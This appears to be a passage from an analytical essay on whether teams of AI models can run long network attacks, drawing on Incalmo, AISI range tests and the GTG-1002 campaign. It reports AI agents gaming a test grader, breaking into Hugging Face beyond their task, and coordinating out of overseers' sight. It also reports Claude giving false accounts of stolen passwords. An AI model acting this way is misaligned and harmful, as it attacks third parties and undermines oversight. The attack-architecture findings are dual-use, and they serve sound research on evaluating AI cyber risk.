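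Voting also helps only if the model is right more often than it makes any one mistake. If it is right 40 percent of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, taking the majority of three votes lowers its success rate to 35 percent. *LEAD* (2026) reports a similar limit in Checkers Jumping, another puzzle. Even with 32 votes on every step, the system could do little better than the model's accuracy at carrying out a single given move, which was too low on larger boards. The paper calls this an "atomic competence barrier". Dividing the task further does not help once the model cannot do the smallest piece reliably, although in a puzzle an ordinary program could carry out the moves instead.

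The weakest assumption is that the tries are independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) states that extra votes gain nothing if errors are perfectly correlated. If the three tries always succeed or fail together on half of all steps, and each try succeeds 95 percent of the time, the success rate per step is about 97.1 percent. Over 32 steps, the success rate is 39 percent, compared with 79 percent if the tries were always independent.

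Using different models may not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. Legal questions differ greatly from network attacks, and specialists with different training might share fewer mistakes. They might share more if they all come from the same base model, as in the cheap arrangement that Normann and colleagues describe.

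Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Even then, one move took 18 votes for no apparent reason. Sinha and colleagues gained little from voting on their running totals, probably because the copies of the model that voted all read the same long record of earlier answers, while each of Meyerson's copies started afresh.

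### Losses between one agent and the next

Extreme decomposition creates many handoffs, which $p^n$ does not account for. In the puzzle, a handoff is a short list of disks that software can pass on exactly. On less structured tasks, agents have to explain things to one another. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) analysed 1,642 records of multi-agent systems running and found that 53.3 percent were labelled as showing misalignment between agents, such as a delegated task going off target.

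The number of handoffs explains little about how often misalignment occurs. In MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems in which several agents write software together, misalignment occurred in about 63 and 62 percent of runs respectively, although the median number of handoffs was 4 in MetaGPT and 14 in ChatDev. If every handoff within a system carried the same independent risk, that risk would be about 22 percent in MetaGPT and 7 percent in ChatDev. Even at 7 percent per handoff, a chain of 32 agents with 31 handoffs would avoid misalignment only about one time in nine.

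A labeled run did not necessarily fail. Fixed software between narrow specialists could pass on results in a strict format, which should reduce the loss. But even a planned handoff can fail often, as Qwen3.5-122B's did in the Palisade experiments.

### Obstacles that no specialist can handle

So far every failure has been a matter of chance, so that another try might succeed. Some obstacles may be ones that no specialist on the team can ever get past. If each step has an independent chance $q$ of containing one, the chance of completing the attack becomes

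$$P = (1-q)^n (p')^n,$$

where $p'$ is the success rate per step on everything the specialists can handle, after any recovery or voting. With $q = 0.05$ and $n = 32$, the first factor is 19 percent. The second cannot exceed 1, so neither retries nor voting can raise the total above 19 percent.

| Specialists' work on obstacles they can handle | Success per step | All 32 steps, $q = 0$ | All 32 steps, $q = 0.05$ |
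|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 95% | 19% | 4% |
| Recovery from 80% of failures | 99% | 73% | 14% |
| Majority of three independent tries | 99.3% | 79% | 15% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 19% |

The two positions differ mainly on the size of $q$. If more training can reduce $q$ to 1 percent, the ceiling is 73 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 97 percent. A team of otherwise perfect specialists would need $q$ below about 2.1 percent to have even a 50 percent chance of success over 32 steps.

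The 5 percent in the table is only an illustration, and none of the studies described here measures $q$ for a network attack. METR's repeated runs suggest that some failures are of this lasting kind. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, the agent either always succeeded or always failed at the task in 83 percent of the sets of runs, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. A second attempt by the same model is therefore less likely to help than the formula for pass@k implies. These were general models, though, and a task on which one model always fails may be easy for a different one.

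The formula also separates bad luck from permanent obstacles too sharply. At the Vienna specialist's 20 percent success rate on Docker, ten independent tries would have an 89 percent chance of at least one success, so Docker would hardly be an obstacle for an attacker who could keep trying. The benefit of retrying would be smaller if success depended on some detail that varied between attempts.

Unfamiliar obstacles probably cluster as well. Suppose half of all networks have none and the other half have one at 10 percent of steps. The average is still 5 percent, but perfect specialists would complete 52 percent of attacks, almost all of them on the networks with no unfamiliar obstacles. This again favours an attacker who can choose among many targets.

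A step may also have a second route around an obstacle. If every step had two routes, each blocked independently 5 percent of the time, both would be blocked in only 0.25 percent of steps, and the ceiling would rise to 92 percent. Fixed software can try the second route only if its programmer listed it. Otherwise a planner has to find it.

Finally, a team can ask a person for help. At $q = 0.05$, a 32-step attack contains 1.6 such obstacles on average, so a person who stepped in once or twice could remove the whole penalty.

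### When a failed attempt has consequences

In the puzzle, a wrong vote has no effect once the other copies outvote it. A failed step in an intrusion can crash the server the attacker wanted to use, or lock the account whose password the attacker was guessing. Sinha and colleagues call self-correction promising for tasks where mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo. If 20 percent of failures are permanent, $r$ cannot exceed 0.8, however well the system notices its mistakes. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time before correction, the chance of completing 32 steps is then at most 73 percent.

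Defenders make retries costly too. Suppose a system can repeat a failed step as often as it likes, but each failure has a chance $d$ of raising an alarm that ends the attack. The success rate per step is then

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}.$$

If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p = 0.95$ and failures never raise an alarm, a system that keeps retrying will eventually complete every step. If one failure in five raises an alarm, the chance of completing 32 steps before an alarm is 72 percent, and if half of failures do, it is 44 percent. An alarm may also lead the defenders to change passwords or disconnect machines, which makes the later steps harder and breaks the assumption that the steps are independent.

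Voting partly avoids this problem. Ten copies of a model can vote on a command on the attacker's own computer without touching the network, so the defender sees only the command they choose. But the vote can draw only on information the copies already have, and some facts, such as whether FreeBSD's protections would stop Mythos's attack, can be learned only by trying.

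## Separating planning from execution in network attacks

The formulas for chained steps assume the list of steps is already known. On a real network, attackers have to work out that list during the attack, and most of what they find leads nowhere. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic used a language model to plan the steps and ordinary software to execute them. They also removed parts of the system one at a time to see which ones it needed.

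### Why models fail when they type the commands

Singer and colleagues first tested existing attack systems on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 hosts (computers). In these systems, the language model writes each command itself. A system succeeded if it reached at least one critical asset, such as a database of personal records.

Of four such systems, using models as strong as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only one took any data, and only from two of the ten networks. That system was a plain command line with a prompt that the team had written with an expert at an AI company. Caldera, an attack program with more than 1,000 ready-made actions and no language model, did no better and often attacked the computer it was running on.

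The team then compared the best system's logs with the team's own handwritten solutions for the two networks where that system had done best. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90 percent of the commands were irrelevant to the goal, such as attempts to guess passwords or attack services that had no flaw. This range probably overstates how badly the models planned, because anyone exploring an unfamiliar network will try things that turn out to be useless, and a solution written afterwards leaves those out.

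When a model did pick a relevant task, it got the commands wrong 6 to 41 percent of the time. A failed break-in also kept the model from seeing anything beyond that machine. Even after a successful break-in, the model often repeated the original exploit for each command it ran on the captured host, while experienced attackers install a program that keeps the connection open. Repeating the exploit became less reliable with each additional machine in the chain.

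The models' contexts also filled up. In one run, 108 commands produced a context of 54,000 tokens, and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think this made it harder for the model to keep to a plan. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from those of the other problems.

### Five tasks and the software behind them

In Incalmo, the language model can choose only five tasks: scan a network, move to another host, gain higher privileges on a host, search a host for information, or take data out. It writes short Python functions that combine these tasks, so one decision can cover many machines. In a run that Anthropic published, Claude Sonnet 3.5 used a single loop to deal with all 48 databases in a copy of the Equifax network.

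A separate program, without a language model, carries out each task the planner chooses. To move to a given host, one program looks up possible routes, finds a known flaw on that host, takes a matching exploit from a library and runs it. To copy data out of the network, another program works out the shortest path back to the attacker and sends the data along it.

Three services support these programs. One is a database of the hosts, software and passwords found so far, which the planner can query. Another searches that database for routes an attacker could take. The third maintains contact with the captured hosts. Software fills the database from the output of its tools, so the planner should not be able to add a password that no tool has found.

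In its attack on the Equifax copy, Sonnet 4 scanned the outer network, found two web servers and broke into one, which gave no access to anything else. It then broke into the other server, searched it, found passwords for the databases and took the data. As the planner, Sonnet 4 had to recognise that the first server was a dead end and try the other, but it never had to work out how to break into a server.

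This division also helps explain why Incalmo reduced planning errors, even though it left the planning to a model. A planner limited to five options cannot waste time guessing passwords. The programs also make many small decisions, such as which flaw to use and which route to send the data by. When the attack began, the software already contained much of the planning that the direct system had to do itself.

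### Results on 40 networks

The main test used 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts. The team designed ten by hand, modelling some on real breaches, and generated the other 30 with a program that chose the layout, flaws and critical hosts at random. Another program checked that every target was reachable. Sonnet 4 attacked each network five times with Incalmo and five times by issuing commands directly, and had 75 minutes for each trial.

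With Incalmo, the model succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 with direct commands. A network counted as a success if the model obtained at least one critical asset in any of five trials, a generous standard similar to pass@5. The gap is also large when measured per trial. With Incalmo, the model succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks and in one to four trials on nine others, so its success rate per trial was between 75 and 88 percent. With direct commands, it did not succeed in all five trials on any network, so its rate was at most 6 percent.

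Incalmo was less thorough than the main result suggests. Across all five trials combined, it obtained every critical asset in only 9 networks and at least half in 21. Sometimes the planner stopped after taking one asset, although it could have queried the route service to check for more. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use.

### What happens when parts are removed

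All the results come from Singer and colleagues, who ran most of their ablations on the ten original networks. In each ablation, they changed or removed one part of the system. In the table, a network counts as a success if at least one trial reached a critical asset.

| Version of the system | Networks tested | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Incalmo with Sonnet 4 | 40 | 37 |
| Sonnet 4 issuing commands directly | 40 | 3 |
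| Incalmo with each of ten planners | 10 | 6 to 9 |
| Incalmo with small planners, results pooled | 10 | 9 |
| Planner without the database and route services | 10 | 1 to 5 fewer |
| Planner without the five high-level tasks | 10 | 0 |
| Sonnet 3.5 as planner and as all five executors | 3 | 0 |
| Sonnet 3.5 as planner and one executor, for moving between hosts | 3 | 3 |

The choice of planner made little difference. With Incalmo, small models including Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini succeeded in nine of the ten networks between them, while larger models issuing commands directly succeeded in two. On the Equifax copy, Haiku took data from 25 databases, while Sonnet 4 without Incalmo took a single file. The paper describes the 25 as "all" the databases but elsewhere gives the number as 48. Small planners could still waste time. In one trial, Haiku broke into all 15 outer web servers twice,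 losing 35 minutes.

Replacing the five high-level tasks with 19 smaller ones, such as reading a file or using one particular exploit, had the largest effect. The smaller tasks mirrored the library that Incalmo's own programs use, and the planner could still consult the database and the route service. None of the ten models succeeded in any network. The models did not have to write the exploits in this test, so faulty commands cannot fully explain the failures of the direct approach. The models also had trouble combining small, working steps, which is a planning problem.

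Removing the services reduced performance less, although GPT-4o mini succeeded in only three networks without them. This test probably understates the services' value, because the programs that carried out the tasks still used them.

The team also replaced the executors with language models. When Sonnet 3.5 did the planning and all five execution tasks, it failed in all three networks tested, and Sonnet 4 gave similar results. When Sonnet 3.5 replaced only the program for moving between hosts, it succeeded in all three. Using several unreliable executors in a row would produce this pattern, because their failure rates compound. The researchers also limited each executor to ten interactions per task to control costs, and a higher limit might have helped. They report promising results for language models at four of the five tasks, not including searching a host for useful information. That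 task may be the hardest to define in advance, because what counts as useful depends on the rest of the network.

### What Incalmo supports

Singer and colleagues conclude that the interface between planner and executors mattered more than the size of the model. This is good evidence for decomposition. A small model that would have failed on its own could direct an attack across dozens of machines once it had a suitable set of tasks, and the executors were ordinary programs, which are as narrow as specialists can be. People also have to build such an interface only once. The researchers have published Incalmo's code, so someone who lacks the expertise built into it could still use it.

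The experiment provides much less evidence about narrow specialist models, because it did not include any. All ten planners, even the small ones, were general models with broad knowledge of computers and networks, and nobody tested a planner without that knowledge. The experiment also did not test whether a developer could train a narrow planner. Caldera's failure suggests that the planner has to be more than a fixed program with a large library, though Caldera was not designed for Incalmo's five tasks and might have done better with them.

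The researchers got meaningful results only with closed models, which users reach through a company's service. When they tried DeepSeek and Llama 3 as direct attackers, the models did not follow instructions or run commands correctly. This limitation has probably weakened, because the newer open-weight Qwen models in the Palisade experiments could break into servers and copy themselves. In 2025, though, the companies providing the planner models that worked could still have detected the misuse or cut off access.

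The networks were also easier than real ones. Nobody defended them, so a failed attempt only lost time, and every flaw was already public. Anthropic's summary of an earlier version with ten networks states that the team had built some of the tools with those scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require new ones. This objection applies less to the 30 generated networks, because their layouts were new. But the same team chose which flaws the generator could use and which exploits went into the library, so the executors could presumably handle almost every step, which would not be true on an arbitrary company's network.

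The three networks where Incalmo failed each required one scan from outside and another from a host inside, which could reveal a database server that was invisible from the internet. The planners seemed to lack the basic knowledge that a scan can show different things from different places. This would be obvious to a person who understands what a firewall does, which supports the view that planning depends on general understanding.

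Singer and colleagues nevertheless propose to fix the problem in software, by teaching the route service which parts of a network can reach which others. That would probably work without requiring the planner to understand more than it does now. But people found the gap by studying the failures afterwards. During a real attack by a team of specialist models, a person would have to be supervising to add the missing rule, so this fix is more useful to someone misusing the models than to models acting without human direction.

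### A stronger model without the toolkit

Anthropic later compared two generations of its models on the Equifax copy. With only a command line and standard security tools, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own computer for passwords, decided that the environment was too restricted and gave up without scanning the target network. With Incalmo, the same model took the data from all 48 databases. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 3.5 already had the necessary strategic reasoning and lacked only technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems on its own. This is doubtful, because giving up before scanning the target is a strategic error, and Incalmo makes that error less likely by offering a scan as one of five options.

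Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without the toolkit, but in only two of five trials. It recognised the famous flaw from how the web application looked, wrote a working exploit from memory and reached the databases through the web server. It took data from at least two databases, far fewer than Sonnet 3.5 had taken with Incalmo. Anthropic described this as success on "a minority of the networks" in an announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026). Without the toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks.

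Good software written by people can therefore partly make up for a model's lack of general ability, and a stronger model needs less of that software. Incalmo shows that a network attack does not always require a strong generalist, while Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that strong generalists will increasingly be able to carry out attacks without people dividing up the work for them.

### When software does the planning

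*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work the other way round. In its system, CheckMate, a conventional planning program keeps track of the attack, and a language model carries out each step and interprets the result. People specify in advance what each action requires and what it may produce. For example, finding a particular web application makes every known attack on that application available. The program lists every action currently possible, and the model picks one.

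The team built CheckMate after watching Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, use Sonnet 4.5 to attack 120 deliberately vulnerable applications. Claude Code did better than every earlier system in the comparison, but it planned erratically. It sometimes downloaded an exploit, then abandoned it for an unrelated idea, or scanned a target thoroughly in one session and superficially in the next. On about a quarter of the tasks, it could not succeed in all three attempts.

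CheckMate gained control of at least an ordinary user account in 88 percent of its attempts, and its success rate was more than 20 percent higher than Claude Code's. On 20 tasks that both systems could solve, CheckMate cost 53 percent less and took 54 percent less time. A fixed program can therefore do much of the planning better than a frontier model, at least against one application at a time. The targets had few or no routes to other machines, so they did not test the planning needed for Incalmo's networks.

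CheckMate still relies on a general model to choose among possible actions and to translate untidy output into facts that the planning program can use. Both jobs are hard to specify. Incalmo avoids the translation because its programs run familiar tools whose output other software can parse. In both systems, the general model chose from a list of actions that people had written beforehand.

A list of tasks is not enough without reliable executors. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) compared attacks in three settings. An expert gave the model an ordered list of subtasks in the first, the model wrote its own list in the second, and it received only a goal and its starting position in the third. The model had to devise the commands each time. The team at Canada's National Research Council tested mainly four general models on two simulated scenarios. Five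 language models then judged what had held back the best run in each setting.

In the first scenario, the expert's list seems to have moved the difficulty from planning to execution. The judges mostly blamed badly constructed commands when the model had the list, and poor planning when it had to write its own. In the second scenario, the judges found planning errors even with the expert's list, because models assumed without checking that a password or permission would work. No model reached the last three of the ten subtasks. None of the 20 judgments of these runs (five for each model) found a meaningful change of approach after a failure.

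The judges were language models whose diagnoses no human checked, and the researchers had selected the best run in each setting, so these figures do not measure how often such problems occur. But they suggest why Incalmo's software executors mattered. An expert can recommend using a certain password next, but this helps only if somebody has established that the password works.

### Who did what in the espionage campaign

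False passwords also caused problems in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The campaign is useful to compare with the experiments because it targeted real organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

According to Anthropic, the operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work. They approved the move from surveying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of data to take.

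The group's framework assigned instances of Claude to jobs such as scanning for flaws, testing passwords and extracting data, and gave them tools for running remote commands, operating a web browser, analysing code and checking whether an exploit had worked. It also combined the results from many sessions and used them to shape the next requests. In this respect it resembled Incalmo's services, but its executors were copies of a general model with tools, while Incalmo's were fixed programs.

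Claude therefore did several things that Incalmo leaves to software or does not attempt. It mapped internal networks with hundreds of services, identified the valuable systems and wrote exploits for the flaws it found. It also tested stolen passwords to find which systems each one opened. In one operation against a database, it logged in, worked out how the data was organised, found the accounts with the most privileges, created a hidden account for later access, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. This took 2 to 6 hours, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving the final selection.

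Claude also kept written records of each attack so that operators could resume after several days or pass the work to others. Anthropic has evidence that the group handed over its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. Because Claude wrote the records, they were only as reliable as its claims about the attack.

Those claims were sometimes false. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it does not say how often they occurred. A database filled by software, like Incalmo's, could have spared the operators some checking, because a program can test whether a password works, though it cannot as easily judge whether a document is secret or important.

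How much of the planning Claude did is unclear. Anthropic describes it in one place as the system that split attacks into tasks, and in another as an execution engine inside a larger system whose logic managed the phases. Both descriptions can be true if the framework set the phases and Claude planned the work within each. But unlike Singer and colleagues' ablations, the report cannot show which part was essential, because Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude and nobody has rerun the campaign with a weaker model or without the framework.

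Skill with particular techniques may also be a poor guide to how dangerous such a group is. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found reason to doubt that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques indicates the level of risk. Evaluators face the same problem when they test models one at a time. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found that combining models can enable harms that neither model could achieve alone.

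With executors like Incalmo's, the espionage group might have been able to use a much cheaper planner against any target whose flaws were already in the library. For other targets, it would still have needed a system that could write new exploits, as Claude did in this campaign.

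## Long attacks and obstacles nobody planned for

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the same open-weight and closed models on separate hacking tasks and on one long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks. But in the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI does not count among the leading hacking models of its time.

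### The same models on short tasks and a long attack

Each of the 70 separate tasks required a model to find or exploit a flaw, work out what a compiled program does, attack a website or break encryption. Eighteen need only a general technical background, and eight usually need at least ten years of security experience. Each model made five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

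The long attack took place on The Last Ones, AISI's cyber range, which is a simulated network for testing attacks of many steps. It has about 20 hosts in four subnets (sections of the network). A model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The milestones include stealing passwords, moving between machines and taking a program apart to see how it works. The model types its own commands rather than getting a short list of prepared tasks, as Incalmo's planners did. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Most models had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

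GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking when AISI ran the tests. On the separate tasks, at every level of difficulty, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the range, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

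Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes the wider gap as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has an interest in this reading. AISI is more cautious and treats the range results as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has only a few ranges, although the others gave broadly similar results. It also points out that a record of where a model stopped does not show why. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for a particular step or been unable to keep planning and working for that long.

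The difference matters for a team of specialists because someone could add a specialist to supply a missing skill, but it is much less clear what to add if the model has lost track of what it was doing. An evaluator could test which problem GLM-5.2 had by starting it at step 12 with all the passwords and access that the earlier steps provide, though AISI does not report doing so. If the model still failed there, a missing skill would be the more likely explanation.

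Both open-weight models are large general models, so the comparison doesn't directly test narrow specialists. It still suggests caution about judging specialists by separate tests, because two models with nearly the same score on 70 tasks can perform very differently on a network.

### Later results on the range

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. A later version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

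With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. But the later version of Mythos also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary computer network around that range's industrial equipment, and Anthropic got past this obstacle with a newer version of the same model.

Even Mythos did better on separate tasks than on the range. AISI found that with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, it succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. The later version had 40 times as many tokens per attempt and still failed in 4 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones. The range would take an expert longer, so length may explain part of the difference.

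In late July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release as open-weight. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts and was apparently the first open-weight model to finish it. The two best closed models finished in 6 and 7 of 10.

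K3 also shows how a list of component skills can mislead. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, K3 never built an attack that let it run its own code, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. An evaluator who considered this skill necessary for attacking a corporate network would have wrongly judged K3 incapable of it, because the range evidently did not require exploits that difficult.

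*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private testing company Irregular, comes closest to measuring recovery. Irregular found that K3 recovered from failed approaches and kept track of an attack more consistently than GLM-5.2. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in the company's suite of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none, though it often completed the survey or an early break-in. Irregular thinks open-weight models now trail the best closed models more in working reliably through a long operation with setbacks than in basic security knowledge. These findings support the generalist side, but Irregular gives no recovery rates, so readers can't check how large the difference is. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion at a time, so its improvement over GLM-5.2 is weak evidence of what a small model could learn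 to do.

### Are some steps much harder than others?

Part of the gap between separate tasks and the range needs no special explanation, because small differences compound over 32 steps. Suppose a model succeeds at each step with probability $p$ and its first failure ends the run. The average number of steps it completes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{32}p^k=\frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}.$$

GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 92 percent per step, and Opus 4.6's average of 16 to about 95 percent. A difference of three percentage points could easily go unnoticed in a set of 70 tasks. GLM-5.2 might therefore have fallen behind on the range because of this small difference, rather than because it lacks a separate ability to sustain an attack.

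The same formula predicts how often each model should finish. The table compares that prediction with the results.

| Model | Average steps | Implied success per step | Expected completions in 10 runs | Actual completions in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 92.2% | 0.8 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 2.5 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 | 3 |
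| Leading American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 99.3% | 8.0 | 6 and 7 for the best two closed models |

Every model finished less often than the formula predicts. Chance could explain any one of these shortfalls, but is less likely to explain all of them. They suggest that the steps vary in difficulty, and that a model often gets through the easier ones before reaching one that usually stops it. This resembles a specialist team reaching a step that none of its models covers.

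The token limit could produce a similar pattern by ending runs that were still making progress. Models can also go back and retry a step, which the formula doesn't account for. To show what causes the pattern, AISI would have to publish how often each model passed each step, which can't be worked out from an average.

### What cheap runs can buy

AISI estimates that a full run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. AISI used other companies to run the open-weight models, so the actual costs may differ. On separate tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so there is little reason to pay for an expensive model when a cheap one can already do the work reliably.

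On the range, cheap runs help only if the model can sometimes finish the attack. One Opus run costs as much as 71 V4-Pro runs. If V4-Pro completes the attack once in 100 runs on average, 71 runs have a 51 percent chance of at least one success. If it always stalls at the same step, the extra runs achieve nothing. Ten runs are too few to tell these cases apart, because a model that succeeds once in 100 runs would still fail all ten about 90 percent of the time.

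Repeated attempts are also easier on a range than on a company's network, because nobody is defending the range's machines and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alert. Outside a test, an attacker would get more use out of 71 cheap runs by trying a different company each time than by repeatedly attacking the same one.

An attacker could also spend the money on longer runs. AISI expects results to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. A longer run would help a model that is progressing slowly, but would do little for one that lacks the skill for its next step.

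Combining models may be the most promising way to save money. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 for less money than any other model, so an attacker might use it until it stalled and then switch to a stronger one. AISI did not report testing this. The stronger model would have to interpret the cheaper one's notes and use whatever access it had gained. The attacker would also need a way to decide when to switch. An evaluator who knows all 32 steps can see when a model is stuck, but an attacker whose model finds nothing for hours may not know whether it is stuck or there is nothing left to find.

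### An attack that began with an impossible task

Experts built a route into The Last Ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had prepared a route or asked them to attack the company. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks its agents discussed on their improvised message board.

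The agents had started leaving one another notes two months earlier, during training tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 12, an agent that could not reach a protein database file it needed left a request for it in an internal software store that many agents shared. Other agents began finding such notes the next day. After agents broke into the store and overloaded it, OpenAI replaced it in early July, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were communicating through the new store within a day.

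The main message board began when one agent asked for help on a task it had judged impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But the paper describing ExploitGym, which they had read, led them to believe that a grader would check how they had found their flags. METR, which investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that OpenAI had no such check and that the agents could have obtained perfect scores by submitting the flags they had.

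Instead, they spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, and most went into Hugging Face looking for information about it. Models in the Canadian tests of attack planning had made a similar mistake when they assumed that a password would work. Having hundreds of agents did not correct the error, because nearly all of them were copies of the same model, many had read the same paper, and newcomers picked up the belief from the message board. Correlated errors weaken voting in the same way, but the scale here was much larger.

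### How the agents divided the work

Before the attack, a long-running agent called PHASEONE did much of the organising. It took over the notes of another agent that had the same task but less of its budget left. It then split the search for a way past the supposed check into several projects and put agents in charge of them. METR estimates that PHASEONE sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received tasks from it, directly or through others.

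The attack on Hugging Face depended more on what individual agents discovered than on coordination by PHASEONE. The agent that had started the board found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had login credentials. On July 10, another agent found working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers disclose private data. After a third agent reproduced and shared the method, hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack.

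That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 managed to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It became one of several coordinators, including an agent called LILY, that assigned other agents to "lanes", each covering part of the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

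Assignments explain only part of this. METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 were interested in the grader. Most seem to have read the board and picked their own jobs, so the planning was spread among many agents, with a few coordinators directing some of it.

The agents also made rules for sharing files and machines. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was not answering. Another agent tested its own copy, announced a countdown, waited for objections, and restored the file. When the first agent returned, it thanked the second and let it handle the changes.

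In other cases the rules failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan, then treated their silence as consent. Some agents ignored requests to hold off, and one complained that somebody had overwritten work it was about to run. Another accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an unwanted action. Fixed software connecting the specialists could have prevented some of these mistakes, but only in the kinds of cooperation its programmer had expected.

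### What the agents did when something went wrong

The agents' containers sometimes reset without warning. A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state, so the agent might not remember what it had just been doing. Messages on the board survived, so the agents could study the problem together even though each had lost some of its memory.

The agents became better at limiting the damage from resets, but they never learned to predict them reliably. After one agent described a reset, another volunteered to cause one on purpose and never came back, and the others warned against repeating the experiment. The agents first blamed resets on the machines running short of memory, but dropped that explanation when some reported resets without a shortage. They then predicted the next wave of resets from very little evidence and were wrong. Some saved copies of their notes on the board, and eventually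 one agent built an automatic log of exactly when resets happened, which METR thinks revealed a minor detail of how they worked.

Some datasets on Hugging Face required their owners' permission, and the site rejected some agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. Agents requested access, looked for other datasets and tried different connections. When Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, one agent correctly concluded that its credentials no longer worked and told the others that this line of work was finished. Another wrongly thought an error meant that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. An agent cannot choose a sensible alternative unless it works out why its first approach failed.

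By then the attack had already lost most of its participants. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. METR does not know why, though it suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply. This decline does not show that the remaining agents needed the coordinators, because many executors stopped at the same time. The attack had also produced nothing useful about the grader, which gave the remaining agents less reason to continue.

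### Would specialists have managed the same attack?

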